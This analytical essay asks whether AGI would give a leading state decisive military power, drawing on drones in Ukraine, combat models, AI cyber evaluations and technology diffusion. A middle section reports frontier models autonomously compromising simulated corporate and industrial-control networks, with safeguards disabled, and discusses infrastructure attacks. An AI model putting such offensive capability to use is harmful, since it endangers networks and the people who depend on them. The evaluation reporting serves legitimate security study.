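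Even the best available plan may be a gamble. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have moved forces from the Low Countries to the Ardennes and cut off the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the best gamble but could not remove the risk. The example also supports the opposing view, because the gamble worked, and France fell in about six weeks to an army with no great technological lead. An AGI that repeatedly found better gambles than its opponents could win many wars, but victory would not be certain in advance, and a government might hesitate to risk its army.

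Massed forces are easy to destroy, so defenders also spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapon, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate the battle might find how to break through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks those losses would still be heavy.

### Faster decisions

Weisiger takes speed more seriously. An AGI might direct drone swarms faster than any human could, or watch the whole battlefield at once, and so overwhelm the defences that stop attacks today. But he expects opponents to respond, because any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, responses to drones range from targeted jamming to simple netting. He also thinks firepower between advanced armies is so intense that no weapon would survive for long. The leading state would have to replace its machines constantly,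 so its rate of production would limit what its AGI could achieve.

Many benefits of speed would also arrive before AGI. An advanced army using ordinary AI would already have them, so AGI would give a smaller advantage against that army than against one without AI. Weisiger concedes that armies without AI would fall even further behind.

James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it. Attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground. Better surveillance and targeting would help both sides, but he sees no reason they would help the attacker's covering fire more than the defender's fire on its advancing troops. More sophisticated mines would help defenders too. Cyberattacks might also discourage offensives, because commanders who suspected that an enemy had penetrated their systems would be less confident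 in any complex operation.

Fearon accepts, however, that before others catch up, the first states to use AGI in battle might seize marginal territory, meaning territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones similarly helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Territory that is marginal in this sense could include Taiwan, which has more than 20 million people. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. Fearon thinks the United States could make its missiles there much harder to destroy by spreading them across submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but it would need time. Taiwan could also use better targeting against the ships that an invasion would require.

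### What drones have done in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best recent test of these arguments. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites French Institute of International Relations figures showing that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. Many of these drones cost a few hundred dollars.

Cheap drones have made attacking extremely difficult in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes a "kill zone" that reaches 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. Neither side has been able to gather enough infantry or heavy vehicles within 30 kilometres of the front to break through. An army needs to concentrate its forces to take ground, but doing so within reach of drones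 gets soldiers killed. This dilemma is central to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College. Since 2025, Russia has mostly attacked by sending one to three infantrymen at a time to slip between Ukrainian positions.

Analysts at Re: Russia estimate that Russia took 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, while suffering more than 400,000 killed and wounded. That is roughly 100 casualties per square kilometre. Russia's average gain fell from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

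Russia's net gain in November 2026 was about 20 square kilometres, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the institute's data. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, or about 3,400 for each square kilometre. That ratio overstates the casualties Russia took to advance, because the net figure subtracts ground that Ukraine retook. Russia seized or consolidated 197 square kilometres, which works out to about 350 casualties per square kilometre. That is still more than three times the 2025 average, though the casualty count is Ukraine's own.

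New weapons have also become much less effective as the other side adapted. In 2022 nearly 70 per cent of Ukraine's GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets. The share fell to about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences had improved, and jamming interfered with the rockets' satellite navigation.

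Defenders can also adapt within weeks. In late summer 2026 Russia began attacking Kyiv with waves of jet-powered drones, which fly much faster than the older propeller models. A machine-gunner told the Kyiv Independent (*With Kyiv's air defense crews*) that he had five seconds to fire at a target. Ukrainian officials said in early September that they were stopping about 60 per cent of the jet-powered drones. By mid-October the rate was 77 per cent, according to the institute's figures as reported in Romanian by Antena 3 (*Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*). Interceptor drones were especially effective, but many relied on an American satellite service, and the rate slipped to 74 per cent when that service failed for ten days.

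The improvement then levelled off. In the last week of November, Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones and Ukraine destroyed 871 of them, again about 77 per cent, according to the General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the other types. The countermeasures worked, but 255 of the new drones still escaped them that week. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". The figures suggest that an advantage may shrink quickly without disappearing.

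Attackers have had some success too. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles near Oleksandrivka got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions, which the institute thinks would have been impossible under 2025 conditions. President Zelensky claims that Ukraine has retaken 875 square kilometres in the area since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). Ukraine had first destroyed air defences and radars, attacked supply lines and killed drone operators, and then won temporary control of the air over small areas. Russia's sudden loss of access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, also helped.

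These attacks weaken Fearon's argument. Drones favour the defender only while the defender's drones and sensors work, and an attacker that disables them first can advance. An AGI that could do this along a whole front might make large offensives possible again. Ukraine has done it only locally, and the institute expects Ukraine's methods to work until Russia adapts. Russia's mechanised assaults in November gained little.

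### What AI has added

Much of the evidence from Ukraine concerns drones rather than AI. When Scharre (2024) described a visit to Ukraine in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, human operators still piloted most drones remotely, so jamming the link could make a drone useless. Autonomy removes that weakness. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that electronic defences over Kyiv block attack drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still strike the city. Ukraine can still shoot these drones down, but it has lost one of its cheapest defences against them.

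Software has also helped Ukraine plan. Since August 2025 all its units have had to use Delta, which combines drone feeds, sensors and weapons into one live picture of the battlefield. The institute credits Delta, together with a reorganisation of the army into corps, with better planning of the 2026 counterattacks. Delta does some of the sensor fusion that enthusiasts expect AGI to perfect, though it is far less capable than an AI general would be. It helped commanders find weak points but did not give them a breakthrough.

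AI could also make defence cheaper. The Ukrainian company F-Drones plans to put AI guidance into a jet-powered interceptor costing about $7,000, compared with $20,000 to $70,000 for other fast interceptors and about $1 million for an air-to-air missile. The interceptor is still in development, though the company claims several successful interceptions.

Armies could use AI to hide their own forces as well as to find the enemy's. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), describes hypothetical "fog of war machines" that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when satellites cannot see them, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. An army without AGI could probably do much of this with ordinary AI.

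None of these uses of AI has won a campaign, though the systems involved are not close to AGI. The war shows how quickly armies can counter new weapons when their opponent innovates at about the same speed, but an AGI might innovate much faster.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Russia and Ukraine are also unusually well matched. The Institute for the Study of War describes the distribution of unmanned systems between them as relatively equal. A state with far more and far better autonomous weapons might fight a war more like the 1991 war against Iraq, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model.

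The Lanchester square law, a simple model from the First World War, gives some idea of the gap required. In this model, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because extra weapons both add fire and force the enemy to divide its own fire among more targets.

The RAND team imagines 300 advanced fighters against 950 cheaper drones, with each fighter nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left. The nine-to-one figure comes from the advantage Germany's first jet fighter had over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. The team suggests that no side could expect a much larger advantage against a sophisticated rival.

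Cheap drones make the problem worse for a leader that relies on quality. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would need to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as each drone for the two forces to be evenly matched. A leader with the best designs could therefore lose to a rival with more factories. But Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could also help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces.

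If the leader had both better and more forces, its losses would fall quickly. The table assumes that the two sides fight until the weaker one has no forces left.

| Leader's strength relative to its rival | Quality needed with equal numbers | Numbers needed with equal quality | Share of its own force the leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 29% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 5% |
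| 50 times | 50 times | 7.1 times | 1% |

By Aschenbrenner's figures, the two sides in 1991 began with roughly equal numbers of tanks, and the coalition lost about one for every hundred that Iraq lost, which is close to the last row. The comparison is loose because it treats air power, training and morale as qualities of the tanks. Still, it suggests that repeating 1991 would take something like fifty times the rival's fighting strength, for example five times as many weapons, each twice as good.

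About ten times the strength would be enough for the leader to defeat an exposed enemy with losses of about 5 per cent. If a prepared defender used cover, mines and decoys to make its weapons five times harder to destroy, the leader would again need about fifty times the strength to keep its losses that low. The model also assumes that every weapon can reach the enemy. If drones forced the attacker to keep most of its force dispersed, extra numbers would help less than the square law implies.

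The leading state's advantage would also have to last long enough for it to win. The short ground war against Iraq in 1991 followed more than five months of build-up and five weeks of bombing. Ukraine has sometimes adapted faster than that. Within about six weeks in 2026, it cut the share of jet-powered drones getting through its defences from 40 to 23 per cent. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, started disrupting Ukrainian supply lines in early 2025 but had lost much of its effectiveness by early 2026. A state that relied on one new weapon would probably have to win within months of revealing it.

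A leader with AGI might instead produce new weapons and tactics continuously. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American technology and national security think tank SCSP, predicts that a force able to adapt overnight "will crush" one stuck in a procurement cycle of several years. Suppose the leader introduced an innovation every two weeks and its rival needed six weeks to counter each one. The leader would then have about three uncountered advantages at any time, although each would be temporary. To keep this up, it would have to manufacture and deploy innovations as fast as it invented them, for the whole war. If the rival could also adapt in two weeks, the leader would have only one such advantage at a time.

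### Getting what the war was for

Even a crushing victory may not bring the political result the winner wanted. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan even though it did not lack military power. He doubts that AGI could solve this problem through propaganda, because even a perfectly worded message would not persuade people to act against their core interests. He thinks people might resist harder if they suspected that an AGI was behind every message favouring the occupier.

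However, AGI could make occupation easier to sustain. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan wore down American support for the wars partly by killing American soldiers. An occupier that relied on AI surveillance and robot police would lose fewer people and might be willing to stay much longer, even if the population never accepted its rule.

The difficulty also depends on what the winner wants. Taking an island or destroying an army requires less control than governing a hostile country. Stopping a defeated rival from building its own AGI would fall in between. The winner could bomb data centres without occupying the country, but it would have to keep finding and destroying new ones as long as the rival tried to rebuild.

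## Could AI cyberattacks cripple a rival state?

Software can be deployed without most of the delays that slow new weapons. Once an AI can break into one well-defended network, its owner can run thousands of copies against thousands of networks. A leading state could therefore use almost all of its lead instead of losing time to manufacturing. This makes cyberattack the hardest case for anyone who doubts that AGI would be decisive.

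Hendrycks and colleagues list, as one route to subnuclear dominance, a cyberweapon that would "suddenly and comprehensively" destroy a state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid and water supply. Such an attack would be much harder than breaking into computers, which is mostly what tests of AI cyber ability measure. The attacker would have to hit most of the important systems before anyone could react, and the damage would have to last.

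### What AI could do in 2026

The best public measurements of AI's hacking ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, and counts how often a model can take one over without human help. One range imitates a small corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours.

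In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the whole attack on the corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, and that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

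AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

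AI cyberattacks also get further with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced the corporate and industrial ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used in an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A state with more chips could therefore get further with the same model.

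On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model could reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI classified the model itself, but AISI soon published a test that supports the classification.

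AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected the range to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Instead, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the models found routes the institute had not intended.

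At that price, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million. Even if attacking real networks cost a hundred times as much, a major power could afford it.

### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy differed from a real network in several ways, some of which made the attack easier and others harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes most of these differences.

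| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Automated security software ran, but no human or AI team watched for intruders or responded | Overstates the threat to well-defended networks |
| A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details | Overstates it |
| One standard Windows protection was off | Overstates it |
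| The network was small, with no old equipment or careless users | Could understate the threat to neglected networks |
| The models had limited budgets and no human help | Understates it |
| The models only had to gain control, not cause damage | Leaves destruction untested |

AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Those safeguards are an obstacle for criminals, but much less of one for a state that controls the model.

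The most important limitation is the lack of defenders. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive software either, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, warns that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British corporate networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

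Attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder. Since September 2026 the NCSC has recorded several intrusions by people using autonomous AI tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The tools exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, but worked much faster than human hackers. Some attacks disrupted their victims' work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for days after one AI-powered hack, a serious nuisance but far from enough to cripple the state.

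### Reaching a whole country at once

A nationwide attack has to stay secret while the attacker gets into one network after another. If each intrusion has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the operation and the attacker needs 100 intrusions, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 87 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. An alert would let other operators disconnect systems, change credentials and search for intruders. AI could reduce this risk by working faster, which would leave less time for a warning to spread. Speed could also make the intrusions easier to detect, and AISI's cyber ranges did not penalise easily detectable activity.

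Some systems can't be attacked over the internet because their owners keep them physically separate from other networks, an arrangement called an air gap. Attackers can still cross an air gap, as they did with Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. But that attack took years to prepare, targeted a single site, and required physically carrying the worm inside. Even if an AI could write such a worm in an afternoon, it would still need a way to get it across the air gap.

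Air gaps protect civilian infrastructure less well than they protect nuclear command systems. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that the energy sector has many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. Engineers want to monitor equipment remotely, and every connection they add for this gives attackers a possible way in.

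Conventional armed forces fall somewhere in between. They can keep their networks off the public internet, but a shared battlefield picture such as Ukraine's Delta is useful only if many units can connect to it, and an enemy might capture or infect those units' devices. Forces can also prepare to fight without their networks. Ukraine's air defences kept stopping most jet-powered drones while their satellite service was down.

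Cyberattacks are hard to test in advance, which protects nuclear forces much better than it protects infrastructure. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance against each of 100 power companies has almost no chance of disabling all of them (0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent), but it can expect to disable about 90, which would be a national disaster. Uncertainty matters more when the attacker needs a particular system to fail at a particular moment. A general who relies on a cyberattack to switch off enemy radars for a dawn air raid has to plan for some of them staying on.

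### How long the damage would last

Victims have usually recovered from cyberattacks quickly. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, after months inside the power companies' networks. Workers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. A second attack, a year later, caused an outage in Kyiv that lasted about an hour.

An AI attacker could strike repeatedly, which weakens this argument. If repairs take three days and the attacker needs 30 days to find a new way in, a system is down about 9 per cent of the time (3 days in every 33). If AI cuts those 30 days to three, the system is down half the time. But repeated attacks would reveal the attacker's methods and give the victim a reason to run equipment by hand, so each new way in might be harder to find than the last.

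Physical damage would be far worse. In a 2007 experiment, American researchers wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent through its control system. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. If the attacker could destroy such equipment and again needed 30 days for each attack, the system would be down about 92 per cent of the time. The claim that AI could cripple a country therefore depends heavily on whether it could break many large machines at once, and not just the computers that run them. Tests on AISI's industrial range have shown that models can take control of a simulated system of this kind, but they provide little evidence of how much real equipment models could destroy. Mechanical safety devices and spare transformers would limit the harm whatever the AI could do.

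Past wars also suggest that damaging a country's infrastructure is a poor way to make it surrender. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Ukrainian government kept working and its army held Kyiv. When Russia later set out to do lasting damage to the power grid, it relied mainly on missiles and drones. Years of those attacks have caused great hardship but have not ended Ukraine's resistance.

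These cases come from a time when skilled human hackers were scarce. AGI would remove that limit, so where Russia attacked three Ukrainian power companies, a state with AGI might attack all of them. But Ukrainians have endured losing electricity to bombardment, and better hacking would not obviously change how people respond to blackouts.

### What a lead of some months would be worth

If cyber task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival can. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed on a network that Astra broke into every time it finished a run. When a network is near the limit of what current models can breach, a short lead could therefore raise an AI's success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

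The leader might therefore manage one very damaging surprise cyberattack. It would gain most by combining this with a conventional attack, for instance by disrupting ports, railways and military communications while its forces crossed a border. Because those forces would have to be ready beforehand, a short cyber advantage is more useful to a state already prepared for war. Against a smaller country without nuclear weapons, the combination could decide the war. A cyberattack alone, if it mostly shut down computers, would probably give the leader days or weeks before the victim restored essential services.

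A lead could also help with defence, because the same AI that finds a weakness for an attacker can find it for the owner. AISI tried several advanced models on its own systems, and every one found problems worth fixing. The British government has used frontier AI to find and fix over 400 flaws in public-sector software. The government's monitoring service has helped cut the average time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to 8, Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A state with a six-month lead could complete about 22 rounds of finding and fixing at the faster pace, compared with fewer than four at the slower one.

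When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it used its lead to launch an effort worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But much of the world runs the same software, so a leading state that publishes a fix also protects any rival that installs it. If it keeps a flaw secret to use in attacks, it may leave its own companies exposed. This conflict between attack and defense is weaker when the rival uses its own products, as China increasingly does, because the leading state can then exploit their flaws at little risk to itself.

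A state with a lead of months could not fix everything in that time, so it would still have many weak points when its rivals caught up. Some old industrial equipment cannot accept updates and has to be replaced. Armed forces often test changes to a weapon's software at length, because a faulty update could disable the weapon. Haigh expects freely available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

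A leading state might hope to avoid retaliation by hiding its responsibility. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert cyberattacks and sabotage undermine threats of punishment because the victim may not know whom to punish. A state might be able to hide its role in a few unexplained failures, but this would be much harder if a whole country lost power and only one state had an AI able to cause it.

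Even a leader that had repaired all its own networks would be safe only from cyber retaliation. A nuclear-armed victim could still fire missiles, and governments have said they might treat a large enough attack on infrastructure as grounds for doing so. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, left open a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure.

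## How quickly can armies and economies put advanced AI to use?

Hacking software can start work as soon as its owner runs it, but most other uses of AI require people to reorganise their work, which usually takes much longer than buying the technology. Erin Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI would be an information technology like the internet, with no military effect until somebody integrated it with hardware or infrastructure.

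Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, armed forces and governments. If diffusion is slow, a state could lead in AI research for years before it became much more powerful, and its rivals could use those years to copy the research or prepare countermeasures. But if diffusion is also slow for the rivals, the first state to put AI into wide use might keep its advantage for a long time.

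### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed adoption capacity theory, a theory of how new ways of fighting spread. He applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which is a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights. The tank was a new technology in the First World War, but the military innovation came in the Second, when Germany combined tanks with other arms in what became known as blitzkrieg.

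In Horowitz's theory, how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. It spreads faster if each unit is cheap and if civilian companies have their own reasons to develop the technology. It spreads more slowly if a force has to rethink its main job, or if the change threatens the status of the officers who run it.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was so committed to battleships that it valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had invested less in battleships, and realised that the planes could do the attacking themselves. Carriers were still hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018 the Chinese navy had spent two decades on carrier operations and was only beginning to become competent.

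Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, according to Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Even a crude nuclear weapon gives its owner enormous power. With AI, the amount of reorganisation required depends on what a force uses it for. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, threatened to be much more disruptive. The US military declined to fund its production, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance.

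AI that only helped to manage battles would probably require new specialist jobs, and armed forces would have to change how they recruit, train and promote people. Letting an AGI run battles would be more disruptive. Horowitz's article deals with AI built for specific tasks, so it does not settle how armies would respond to AGI.

Slow adoption can help the leader when its rivals are the slow ones. In the mid-nineteenth century, railways, rifles and the telegraph reached every European country at about the same time. Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly, and it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871. Other armies then reorganised to match it, and Prussia did not gain control of Europe.

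The leader's advantage depends on how quickly it adapts compared with its rivals. If a state with a 12-month lead takes 36 months to reorganise its forces and its rival takes 12, the rival is ready a year earlier. If those times are reversed, the leader has the only reorganised force for three years.

### Why inventing first may matter less than spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains more, even if another country invented it. Many other theorists expect a country to rise by dominating the newest industries. Drezner, Wei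 and colleagues (2025) discuss the book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany had the leading chemists and a dominant chemical industry, but the United States gained more because it applied basic chemical processes in many industries. Ding attributes much of the difference to education. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt an invention to a paper mill or a food factory, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

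Computing is a more recent case. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, even though Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, but in July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

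The case is an imperfect test of Ding's theory. David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to match the US economy. Daniel Drezner, another contributor, thinks the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose.

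Ding also explains a different outcome from a decisive strategic advantage. The countries he studied gained economic leadership over decades, but this did not let them dictate terms to everyone else. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that a state can convert economic strength into military strength, so gradual gains may still matter a lot. He thinks the United States is better placed than China on AI because software skills are more widespread among Americans, although China's government is now trying to spread AI quickly.

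### From a model to a changed organisation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why diffusion takes so long. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages: researchers invent a method, developers build products that use it, people and firms start using those products, and finally organisations, laws and social norms change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the later stages to the same degree.

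The later stages also speed up or slow down the earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the process as a series of feedback loops, in which developers learn from real use what they need to fix. Self-driving cars took decades partly because their developers had to learn from actual roads. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, a laboratory instead builds superintelligence in relative isolation.

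Factory electrification shows why the last stage can take longest. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing the release of a product with its diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new AI model overnight, but most of them may not use it for anything demanding. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but the figure includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about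 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

They argue that AI would still spread slowly even if it achieved recursive self-improvement, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the high cost of failing to modernise it. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

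### Decisions that a clever design does not settle

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production lines, which would involve "a thousand tiny policy decisions". Turning the finished drones into a working military force would take thousands more. The people making these decisions would want different things, and each would know things the others did not.

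Fearon compares the resulting limits to a law of physics because mathematicians have proved some of them. Suppose three armed services have to decide who will control the swarms.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | A new joint command | Regional commands | Each service separately |
| Navy | Regional commands | Each service separately | A new joint command |
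| Air force | Each service separately | A new joint command | Regional commands |

Suppose three voters prefer a joint command to regional commands by two to one, regional commands to separate control by two to one, and separate control to a joint command by two to one. However intelligent an AGI is, it cannot find the option the majority prefers, because every option loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings of three or more options must break at least one of a few modest conditions, unless one person dictates the result.

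In the armed forces, a defence minister could dictate the result, but would depend on what the services reported. A service that wanted to keep its pilots would have a reason to exaggerate how hard they were to replace. Fearon cites another theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that no general method of making collective choices can guarantee honest answers unless it gives one person all the power.

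These theorems rule out a perfect procedure, but governments already manage with imperfect ones, and AGI might find better ones. An AGI that could read every maintenance log and email would catch many exaggerations. The theorems also don't address how long a decision should take. Fearon's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some delay, but it cannot show whether the delay would last months or decades. He thinks the state that gained most might be the one that used AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that its success in doing so would depend more on its government and society than on AGI.

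### How far firms have got

Recent surveys show that firms are adopting AI quickly but have so far seen limited benefits. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about profits and about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
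| US firms that use AI at all (Census Bureau) | About 18% (November 2025) | About 22% (July 2026) |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are expanding their use of AI agents (McKinsey) | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profits, however small (McKinsey) | 39% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

If the Census figure kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption usually speeds up before it levels off, and if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points and eventually reached every firm, it would reach half in late 2029. Both dates are extrapolations from eight months of data, and they count firms that may use AI only to draft emails.

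McKinsey's figures suggest that wider use of AI has not yet helped more companies make money. This could be a delay like the one Solow noticed in 1987. Firms may also pass their savings on to customers or spend them competing with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think such competition happens in legal services, where AI lets both sides do more work without much benefit to society.

Even when many people use AI, they may use it for only a small share of their work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are probably too low now.

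The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Suppose writing code takes up 36 per cent of the time needed to release a product, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, developers can release about 30 per cent more products in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could release only about 56 per cent more. For a larger gain, AI would have to speed up the other work too.

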